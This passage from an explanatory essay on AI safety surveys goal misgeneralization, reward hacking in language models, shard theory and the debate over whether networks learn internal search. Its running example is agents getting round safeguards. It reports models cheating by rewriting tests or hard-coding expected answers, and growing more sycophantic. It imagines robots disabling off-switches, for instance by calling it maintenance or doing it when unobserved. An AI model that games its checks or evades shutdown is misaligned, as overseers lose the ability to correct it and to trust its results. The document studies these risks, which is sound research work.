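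It nevertheless won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black. Taking pieces usually helps in ordinary chess, and it is Black's whole objective in Horde. A learned response can therefore work against a new obstacle without any understanding of it. The network did much worse on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where it still made legal moves 90% of the time but chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

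A policy's success in a new situation also depends on its opponents. The network played both people and bots online, and its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose the benefit of memorized openings when the pieces are shuffled. A safeguard designed by people may likewise be weaker in unfamiliar conditions, so a policy that has become less competent could still get past it.

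### Competent behavior with the wrong aim

A robot that gets stuck in front of a new safeguard fails without defeating it. A more dangerous failure is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

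In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to value them as if they were the reward. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar result that is closer to the off-switch case. Agents gained a point for each apple they collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught them. They could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. A robot that had learned to disable a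 device that interrupts it might similarly keep disabling such devices when they no longer reduced its reward.

Both kinds of failure can occur in the same agent. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skillfully and accumulated penalties, which it could observe. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They define a goal by what behavior achieves, so an agent can have a goal in this sense without representing it internally. The experiments therefore don't show whether these agents search inside their networks.

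More varied training often corrects the goal a policy learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Training on episodes of 100 steps, some of which continued after the monsters were gone, stopped the agent from overvaluing shields. In both cases the experimenters knew what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to reduce the need for such knowledge by searching for environments where the policy has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best possible result. Agents trained this way on small grids were less likely to pursue the wrong goal, though the method did not always find the policy required by the theory.

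The order of training also affects what carries over. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes, some of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained in two stages still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when it no longer earned a reward. When the two targets shared a feature, agents learned less about the second target's new feature.

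Restraint learned early might survive later training that doesn't reward it, but so might a habit of getting around restrictions. The mazes were too simple to show which is more likely in a large model.

### Misconduct and restraint in language models

Experiments on reward hacking in language models give some evidence about larger systems. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, how a model cheated depended closely on its training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had seen a few examples of cheating before reinforcement learning cheated almost exclusively by changing the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered how to cheat through reinforcement learning alone never changed the test and instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Each model seems to have stored a particular trick, but cheating also increased on HumanEval, a set of ordinary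 programming problems that the models had not trained on.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a clearer case of a policy using a new trick. Its method channels unwanted behavior into a removable part of the network. With that part still in place, a Qwen3 model trained on the arithmetic puzzles cheated on two other sets of programming problems. On HumanEval, it overwrote the test code, as it had in training. On LeetCode problems, it wrote the expected test answers directly into its program, which it had not done in training. But the experimenters had built both environments to resemble the original, so they were testing the model against a variant of the original safeguard more than a new kind.

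Misconduct can also spread between less similar tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training for sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for deception in models that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and calls its evidence of an early warning sign only suggestive.

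These results are hard to assign to a single row of the table at the start. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about many tests, permissions and restrictions, so a trick that is new to one stage of training may resemble something the model learned earlier. Many models also write out their reasoning, which can let them compare options in a new situation instead of only repeating a stored response. The experiments are still evidence against stored responses being the whole explanation, because training on one task changed behavior on others.

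Training a model against one way of gaming its reward can also reduce others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, a model had padded its answers to raise its score, and training against sycophancy shortened them from 347 to 178 tokens. Training against padding cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. Training against sycophancy had a weaker effect on cheating in code, which fell from 61.3% to 48.2%, so restraint learned in conversation would be a poor substitute for training a coding agent on the safeguards it will face.

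## The view that trained agents are collections of context-dependent habits and values

An agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters have gone looks more like a bundle of habits, each tied to the circumstances that produced it, than an agent pursuing a single goal. Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, describes trained agents in general this way. Turner also used it to argue that an agent can plan competently without looking for loopholes.

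Turner and Pope began with how people form values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward circuitry. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, this produces an influence on decisions that becomes active around friends. Turner calls this influence a "shard" and uses "value" to mean the same thing.

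On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Pope argued that artificial networks learn in much the same way. In Pope's account, the brain mostly learns by predicting what its senses will report, and a small amount of reinforcement directs the result. Language models likewise learn to predict text before developers train them with rewards. If the analogy holds, how people come to care about things is evidence about what training does to an AI system.

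Turner's example of a shard is a liking for candy, broken down into many small rules. One rule makes a person grab candy that is in view. Another makes the mouth water when a fairly hungry person hears the word. A third gives the person's planning ability the subgoal of getting candy when the person is hungry and the plan under consideration could lead to some. So shards range from triggering reflexes to giving a planner subgoals. According to the theory, an agent can search at decision time, but its active shards direct the search.

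Turner describes shards as "bidding" for actions, which means that they make some actions more likely. One simple way to write this is

$$\pi(a \mid c) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i(c)\, b_i(a)\Big),$$

where $w_i(c)$ is how active shard $i$ is in context $c$, and $b_i(a)$ is how strongly it favors action $a$. Suppose that a robot's delivery shard is always active and adds 4 to the score of the direct route. A second shard adds 6 to the detour by the off-switch button, but only when the button is in view. The robot then takes the detour 88% of the time if it can see the button and 2% of the time if it can't. A developer who tested it in a room where a shelf hid the button would probably conclude that it was safe.

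### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner's best-known claim is that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that training an agent with reward doesn't automatically make the agent pursue reward. Reward changes the weights so that the computations that led to it become more influential. For example, an operator might press a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen the robot's ability to recognize trash and its tendency to pick it up. The robot may later learn that pressing the button itself would trigger an update. Turner sees no particular reason for the robot to press it, because training has strengthened computations about trash and none about the button. A robot that cares about trash even has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would retrain the robot into one that presses buttons.

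Turner also answered two arguments that trained agents will seek reward. The first is that some proofs guarantee a learner will find the policy with the highest reward. These proofs assume that the learner tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for reward, so it must produce agents that seek it. Turner replied that evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. If the goal is always the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as strongly as it favors getting reward.

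The writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner had focused on policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He agreed that AIXI, an idealized planner with unlimited computing power, would maximize its reward. He suggested that the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation is search at run time, so his claim is strongest for learned policies.

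Even there, it covers only one way an agent might come to circumvent a safeguard. The robot that learned to disable its off-switch after pressing the button by chance didn't need to want reward. Turner accepts that chance presses can teach the same habit with a reward button, and he advises keeping the button away from an AI system until the system can predict the effects of pressing it. That is feasible for one button in a laboratory, but much less so for every test and permission check that a coding agent encounters. Pope added that an AI system might want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

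Turner has revised part of this argument because of language models. In 2022, he thought that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. He has since withdrawn this claim for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials. Turner distinguishes rewriting the reward function from cheating on tests, which is common in language models and involves finding an unintended way to score well while leaving the reward mechanism alone. The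 distinction matters for predicting what a model will do next, but a model that rewrites a test has defeated the safeguard either way.

### Pleasing an evaluator and having values

Turner's argument about loopholes begins with a mother who wants her child to take school seriously. In one version, she makes the child care about what she would judge to be hard work, and in the other, about working hard.

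The first child models the mother's judgment and looks for the plan she would rate highest. If the child considers only a few ordinary plans, the highest-rated one will probably involve real work. As the child gets smarter and considers more plans, some will rate highly only because they exploit a mistake in her judgment, and the highest-rated plan is very likely to be one of these. To keep the child working, the mother would have to correctly judge every plan the child could think of. A filter on an explicit planner's output would likewise have to correctly judge every plan the planner could find.

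Statisticians call a milder form of this problem the optimizer's curse. Suppose several plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the evaluator overrates the highest-rated plan by 0.85$\sigma$ if there are 3 plans, 1.16$\sigma$ if there are 5 and 3.24$\sigma$ if there are 1,000. With errors of this kind, searching more widely does limited harm. Turner is more concerned about rare plans that the evaluator overrates enormously, such as one that manipulates the evaluator. A very wide search will find such plans, but a person choosing among three research projects almost certainly won't.

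Turner describes the second child's first day at school, when the child's friends are talking about a video game before class. The child predicts that listening will lead to daydreaming in math, and so to learning less. This prediction activates the shard for hard work, which gives the child's planning ability the subgoal of getting away. The child asks a friend about a homework problem and starts walking. The child rates plans along the way but doesn't try to find the plan with the highest possible rating.

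The same mechanism applies to thoughts about what to think next. Take an agent that chooses plans because it expects them to produce diamonds. It doesn't search for plans that would overwhelm its own judgment, because it can predict that doing so would leave it deluded and with few diamonds. An agent that wants high ratings has no such reason to hold back, because a rating obtained through delusion is still high. Turner writes that "values steer optimization; they are not optimized against." He sketches the diamond-seeking agent as a program that starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five possible changes at a time. It adopts a change if it predicts the change will produce more diamonds, and stops when it can no longer find an improvement.

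Pope similarly separates two roles of values, influencing which plans come to mind and ranking the plans that do. People thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building imagine firefighters carrying her out, not an explosion that throws her body clear. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope on AXRP, objected that plans also come to mind because they are familiar or easy. Pope agreed in part, and suggested that people tend to call an influence a value if they and others endorse it. The objection matters because an agent's failure to think of a way around a safeguard may mean only that it has never needed one.

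### A circumvention that no shard calls for

Unlike the explicit planner on the off-switch grid, an agent made of shards may never consider the button. For example, a robot might learn to make deliveries in warehouses where nothing interrupted it, forming shards that favor heading for the goal, going around crates and saving steps. When it first enters a warehouse with an interruption tile, the routes it considers come from those shards, and none includes pressing a button. This is the strongest argument that a system without explicit search avoids the filter problem.

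Whether the robot presses the button depends on what else it has learned. If it once had to open jammed doors, a shard for clearing obstacles might become active near the tile. The delivery shard might also give a planner the subgoal of getting past the corridor, and a planner with a good model would find the button.

The child walks away from the video game conversation after predicting that it will weaken the influence of the shard for hard work. A robot that values deliveries could similarly predict that an off-switch will prevent some of them, and avoid the switch. Turner's argument explains why an agent would protect its values from corruption, but the same behavior could defeat off-switches, which people build partly so that they can overrule an agent's values.

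A robot would be safer with a shard that opposed interfering with its operators. But Turner expects that a plan serving one shard can sometimes be framed so that another shard doesn't oppose it. In his example, a shard for luxury goods favors buying a golden laptop, and a shard for altruism favors it too because the plan is framed as a way to stimulate the economy. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people. A robot's plan to disable an off-switch might similarly be framed as maintenance. Turner thinks the problem should disappear once an agent is smart enough for its shards to reach a settlement, but this is a conjecture.

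### Where the plans come from

Rohin Shah, lead author on the experiments with apples and shields, argued in a comment under Turner's post that considering two or three plans instead of all possible plans provides no safety by itself. The few plans are not a random sample, so the risk depends on how the agent generates them. If each plan has probability $q$ of circumventing a safeguard, the chance that at least one of three does so is 0.3% when $q$ is one in a thousand and 87.5% when $q$ is one half. Considering only a few plans therefore helps only if $q$ is already low, which depends on training.

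Shah also thought that the comparison between the two children assumed the mother had succeeded with one of them. She might instead produce a child who values doing difficult things, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, because no part of the agent is searching for their weakest point. For example, someone who loses the rule about salivating still likes candy. Shah answered that the worry was mistaken rewards, not missing rules. If people mistakenly reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds, it may learn to value pictures, and it will then use all its planning ability to make them.

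They also disagreed about whether Turner's program escaped his own criticism. A loop that proposes changes and keeps those with a better predicted result looked to Shah like another system that optimizes an evaluator. Turner said the difference lay in the part that generates the changes. Training an agent to obtain high ratings would teach it to propose plans such as studying the evaluator's code, while training it to obtain diamonds would teach it to propose plans about diamonds. He admitted he had no exact definition separating the two kinds of agent.

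This reply makes the argument depend on training history, as Shah had said it should. That history is unfavorable for some current systems. Developers reward coding models for writing programs that pass tests, and Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to pass by changing the test. By Turner's reasoning, such a model is likely to generate more plans that involve changing tests.

### Whether learned values survive reflection

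In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner described how training might produce an agent that cares about diamonds. The agent would first learn to walk to a diamond, then to win simulated chess games and solve real mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each task. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the proposal in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*.

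Soares argued that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot, while tasks that require real thinking would also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world. He thought any goal related to diamonds would probably be a cluster of substitutes, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds. Turner replied that his curriculum did include difficult tasks, and that the agent could learn these other goals as well as caring about diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might be hard to form properly, and called this a likely way for the plan to fail, but thought fairly simple changes to training might fix it.

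Soares was mainly concerned with what happens when an agent examines its own conflicting values. Many people who couldn't kill a large number of others face to face could still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might conclude that they should care more about distant people or less about nearby ones, and their original habits don't determine which. Turner answered that an agent's current values influence how it reflects. If diamonds dominate its decisions, it will reject any change to its values that it expects to lead to fewer diamonds.

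A commenter on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* thought that the shards closest to the planning machinery, such as a drive to investigate or to gain power, would have an advantage in this process because they would do most of the reflecting. Safety-related shards might be more like an urge to eat ice cream on sight, which people notice and plan around. An agent that had learned to leave its off-switch alone could treat this restraint as an obstacle. Turner's reply gives a reason to expect the dominant shard to survive, but respect for a safeguard is unlikely to be the dominant shard in a system that developers train mainly to complete tasks.

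Commenters also drew opposite conclusions from human history. One pointed out that people haven't given up having children as they became more knowledgeable and powerful, although evolution gave them many other desires. Another replied that birth rates fall with education and income, and that some people oppose having children at all because they are concerned about suffering.

### From habits to a general planner

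In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis described how a bundle of habits could develop into an agent with a unified goal. At first, the agent has heuristics, which are rules that recommend actions in response to some part of its world model. Fixed rules are not enough in a sufficiently complicated environment, so training also produces a general planner that finds actions that would bring about a desired state, given a world model.

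Training improves the agent in small steps, and discarding the heuristics would remove most of what it has learned. Ruthenis therefore expects training to make the heuristics control the planner. They determine which problems it works on, steer it away from some ideas and sometimes override its answers. Shard theory describes much the same arrangement, but in Ruthenis's model it is only a stage. The planner works better if it can model why the heuristics produce their outputs, so it begins to analyze them.

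Ruthenis illustrated this with someone who becomes alert on hearing a crunching sound in a forest at night. By reflecting on the reaction, the person can turn it into an explicit rule about noises, and then into the goal of not being ambushed. With that goal in mind, the person can think of precautions that the original reaction never included, such as camping away from a noisy waterfall. With further reflection, the person can combine this goal with others into a broader one, such as avoiding death.

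The broader goal may then replace the habits it came from. In another of Ruthenis's examples, a person who instinctively avoids murder decides that the important thing is to reduce deaths, and becomes willing to kill a serial killer. Similarly, a robot with a learned reluctance to touch its off-switch might conclude that the purpose of the reluctance was to avoid upsetting its operators. It might then disable the switch when no one would find out.

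Turner found the model thoughtful but saw no reason why the heuristics should lose control. He thought the planner probably develops from heuristics that come to use shared machinery, and that generalized shards could direct any study of the agent's own habits. He also denied that consistent preferences require a single goal that the agent always maximizes, and described utility as more like a yardstick for trade-offs in particular contexts. Ruthenis responded that a planner with one goal can construct whatever habits a new environment requires, while habits without such a planner tend to fail there.

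Habits are not a reassuring protection for a safeguard under either account. In both, a capable agent has a planner that can find ways around a safeguard if it has a goal that the safeguard obstructs. The accounts differ on how long a learned restraint would keep influencing the planner.

### Habits and goals inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, 2023) looked for context-dependent goals inside a trained agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, to steer a mouse through a maze toward cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

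Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An efficient route planner would not need the straight-line distance once it knew the path length, so the mouse's behavior looks more like an attraction that grows stronger when the cheese appears close.

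About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. A channel is a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations in the 128 channels to a high value. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

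The edits only partly controlled where the agent went, and they worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

The results fit shard theory's prediction that a network has several goals, which compete depending on context. They don't rule out search, because a planner that stores its target in one place would also change course if someone changed the target, and the experiments didn't establish how the network gets from a target to a route. They show that a network can represent a goal separately enough for its navigation skills to serve a new one. A learned skill at getting past obstacles would then be more dangerous than a fixed sequence of moves, because it could serve new goals too.

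### Arithmetic from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the rules behind a skill in more detail. They studied how four language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" when they must give the result immediately as one token. To find the components that mattered, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on one problem while replacing one component's activation with its value from another problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

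In Llama3-8B, the identified components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic problems it could solve. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely as answers. An automated comparison matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic.

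Suppose that for 226 − 68, one rule selects numbers from 150 to 180, another selects numbers ending in 8, and a third selects numbers below 165. No single rule gives the answer, but only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither follow a general procedure for arithmetic nor memorize every problem. They found the same mechanism early in training, so it doesn't seem to be a leftover from an earlier method.

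These models are now old, and many current ones can work through a calculation in writing, but the finding is still a useful example of how many cases a collection of rules can cover. There are 501,501 additions of two whole numbers, including zero, with a sum of at most 1,000. A few thousand neurons can cover so many cases only because different combinations of them produce different answers.

Finding simple rules in individual neurons doesn't show whether the rules together amount to a world model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. Researchers repeatedly train the network on small artificial datasets consistent with a particular world model, and examine how it extrapolates from each. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should tend to extrapolate according to Newton's laws. A similar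 test could train a warehouse robot on a few examples of unfamiliar switches, and check whether it generalizes from what the switches control or from what they look like. Only a robot that generalized from what they control would be likely to recognize a new kind of off-switch as something that could stop it.

### Rules that add up to a circumvention

A robot controlled entirely by heuristics could still get round a safeguard. One rule might do this directly, such as a learned rule to press the button whenever the agent starts on the off-switch grid. Several harmless rules might also combine to have this effect, as heuristics combine in arithmetic. Suppose a robot has learned, in different places, to avoid floor tiles that slow it down, to approach panels beside blocked corridors and to press any button within reach. In a warehouse with an interruption tile, these rules could lead it to press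 the button that disables the interruption, even though training never rewarded that sequence and the robot never compared two routes.

The developers of such a robot would have no single rule to remove. Even finding everything that contributes to a known behavior is difficult. Mini and colleagues searched for the channels that tracked the cheese and found 11, but they missed part of the mechanism.

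## Arguments over whether training produces networks that search internally

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that ordinary training might produce networks that search internally, without anyone intending it. Such a network would find the plan of disabling an off-switch whenever its model predicted that doing so would further its objective, whereas a bundle of rules disables the switch only if the rules happen to combine in that way.

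Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on how a system computes, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and the training process the base optimizer. The network's own objective is then whatever produced good scores in training, which may not be what the reward measured.

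### Optimizing in training or at decision time

One can measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Reliable performance in an environment takes some minimum number of bits, and either training or the finished network can supply them. Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice with a toy model. Suppose that an environment has $N$ different instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It costs $f(x)$ of them to produce a network that can supply $x$ bits of its own at decision time, and training divides the rest among the instances. The best choice is

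$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Bits used in training have to cover every instance, whereas the network can use all of its own bits on the current one. For example, suppose $P$ = 10,000 and $f(x) = 10x^2$, and the instances are warehouses with different layouts.

| Warehouses | Best $x$ | Bits per warehouse | Bits per warehouse without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
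| 100 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

Searching at decision time adds almost nothing with ten warehouses but more than triples the total with a thousand, where training devotes its whole budget to the ability to search. But a network has limited computation for each decision. If that limits $x$ to 5, the total for a thousand warehouses is 14.75 bits, and search has a much smaller advantage.

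This argument depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy. The chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations performed well on positions it had never seen, so the effective $N$ can be far smaller than the number of situations.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to appear where training is biased toward compact policies. A list of every turn through one long maze is longer than a general method for finding paths, so a strong enough bias toward short descriptions might produce a general maze solver even if training used only one maze. They suggest that predicting people could have a similar effect, since people often plan and a network could reuse the machinery that models their planning for its own search. A network that can store intermediate results and return to them can also search more extensively.

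Other conditions make internal search less likely. A table that learns each output separately can never be an optimizer, and a penalty on computing time favors working out good heuristics in advance. Search may also be hard for training to reach, because gradient descent improves a network in small steps and half of a search algorithm may be of no use.

Hubinger and colleagues' best-known guess is that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written tree search would plausibly have to learn something like one internally, given realistic limits on computation. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside networks that play chess and Sokoban. Later networks of this kind also play chess at master level, but that alone doesn't confirm the guess, because good heuristics might be enough to reach that level.

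### Search by constraints and subproblems

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defined general-purpose search as any process that takes in a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. He noticed that people who doubted the argument tended to picture search as "babble and prune", generating whole candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. Wentworth agreed that this is inefficient, but said that people don't plan this way and that not all search algorithms work this way.

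Someone planning a trip to the grocery store uses constraints to narrow the options, rather than imagining thousands of trips and ranking them. Free time is scarce, so the person looks at the calendar first, while stores are plentiful, so the location can wait. Frozen food has to go straight home, which points to the end of the day. Each constraint rules out many plans at once. Route-finding programs also work on parts of a problem. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and builds on those.

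Wentworth argues that a search can be both efficient and general, even though efficient search needs heuristics and heuristics tend to be specialized, because there are general ways to produce heuristics. The best understood is relaxation, which means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem that remains and using the answer as a guide. If one ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. A search can then use the straight-line distance to choose which corridors to try first. Heuristics of this kind depend on the environment much more than on the goal, so they still work when the goal changes.

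On the off-switch grid, such a search might first ignore the interruption tile and find the direct route. With the tile put back, this route fails half of the time. The search then has the smaller problem of crossing the corridor without an interruption, which it solves immediately if its model includes the button. It finds the button after considering very few plans because it treats the safeguard as a constraint and looks for a way to remove it.

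Wentworth expects training to favor general-purpose search for two reasons. First, a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. If the training problems are varied, a few general tools need fewer parameters than many special ones. Second, search is recursive. Finding a route to Sacramento is the same kind of problem as finding one to Seattle, so a routine that accepts any destination can be reused on each part of a problem. Thane Ruthenis, who described how habits might develop into a general planner, added in a comment that agents keep encountering situations for which they could not have memorized a response, which creates direct pressure toward generality when failure is fatal.

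Another commenter asked whether solving a constraint also requires some babbling. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine for small subproblems but scales badly with the number of things a plan has to specify, so most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones.

### Vendrov's argument from a fixed budget

Wentworth was partly answering Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), which argues against the claim that training favors compact programs and therefore favors search. The usual measure of compactness is the length of the shortest program that produces a behavior, which ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably among the shortest sorting programs, but it is too slow for all but very short lists.

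People who write programs care about length because their time is limited, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov's example is a computation with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Evaluating each candidate uses resources that the network could have put into a better direct policy. Vendrov therefore expected training to produce something closer to a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

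Randomized mazes and similar domains are exceptions because they have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search may be efficient compared with the alternatives. The argument also covers only search, not control. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference without considering alternatives, and a network could pursue goals through a more elaborate version of this process. Such a network might also get around a safeguard, though Vendrov's intuition was that control is less likely than search to generalize catastrophically.

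In the comments, it turned out that the two meant different things by "search". Vendrov called a program more search-like the more actions it enumerates and evaluates. Wentworth answered that this was only "brute force search", and that skilled human problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov thought that a person who directly evaluates a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching, and said that Wentworth's definition seemed to include methods that solve equations without trying possible solutions. Another commenter objected that the definition seemed to include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes any method specific to a small number of problems.

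They disagreed less once they had cleared this up. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov accepted that general ways of producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect internal algorithms resembling A*, a standard route-finding method, despite the computation they require. He thought the point about recursion applied only to networks that can feed results back into the same layers, which the popular architectures of the time could not do.

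Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness. If training strongly favored policies that need few parameters, he argued, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed about a factor of two before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that the freedom to vary may be spread over combinations of parameters, so that no individual parameter can be deleted. He also suspected that a preference for small weights, which Vendrov accepted as the real bias of training, amounts to a related preference for simplicity. They did not settle the disagreement, which matters because compactness is the main reason for expecting search in networks whose training tasks are not especially varied.

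### What storage and layers allow

A small calculation shows where the budget becomes a problem. Suppose a robot on a 10 × 10 grid can move in 4 directions and may need 20 moves to reach its goal. There are

$$4^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

sequences of 20 moves. Storing one byte about each would take 1.1 terabytes, for a single layout. Enumerating them is no better. Vendrov's illustrative network performs 5 billion multiply-adds in total, so even at one multiply-add per sequence it would need about 220 times its whole budget.

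But many sequences lead to the same state, so a search doesn't have to treat each one separately. The robot can be in any of 100 cells, with the off-switch button pressed or not, which makes 200 states. Starting from the goal, a search can mark every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on. Each round checks 200 × 4 = 800 moves, and 20 rounds cover every route of up to 20 moves, including those that go by the button.

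All 800 checks in a round can happen at the same time, which suits a neural network because each layer performs many operations in parallel. Each layer has to wait for the one before it, so the number of layers limits the number of rounds but not the amount of work in each. If each layer carries out one round, this search needs about 20 layers.

More parallel work can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose the network records the distance between every pair of states instead of only the distance to the goal. If it knows all routes of up to $k$ moves, it can join them in pairs to find all routes of up to $2k$:

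$$d_{2k}(i,j) = \min_m \big[d_k(i,m) + d_k(m,j)\big].$$

Five rounds of doubling cover routes of up to 32 moves. Each round compares 200³ = 8 million combinations, and the 40,000 distances fit in 40 kilobytes. A complete search of this grid is therefore well within Vendrov's illustrative budget.

| Method | What it stores | Serial rounds per decision | Result in a new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | An action for every layout and state | 1 | None |
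| Compact rule | A few conditions | 1 or a few | Good only if the rule happens to fit |
| Enumerating sequences | How moves work | 20, with 1.1 trillion sequences in parallel | Best plan |
| Spreading from the goal | How moves work, and 200 distances | 20 | Best plan |
| Doubling | How moves work, and 40,000 distances | 5 | Best plan |

The table becomes impractical once layouts vary, because 100 cells that can each be open or blocked allow about 10³⁰ layouts. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* notes more generally that an unlimited lookup table could imitate an agent perfectly, but real models have limited memory and must fill the gaps between stored responses. Pattern-matching fails where the right action can't be interpolated from a fairly small pool of examples.

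Search gets harder as the world gets more complicated. Every independent two-way switch doubles the number of states, so 20 more switches turn 200 states into about 210 million. A single round of spreading from the goal would then check over 800 million moves, which is more than a layer in the example can do. The network would have to ignore most of the switches and search only over those that matter, so it would again need Wentworth's constraints and heuristics.

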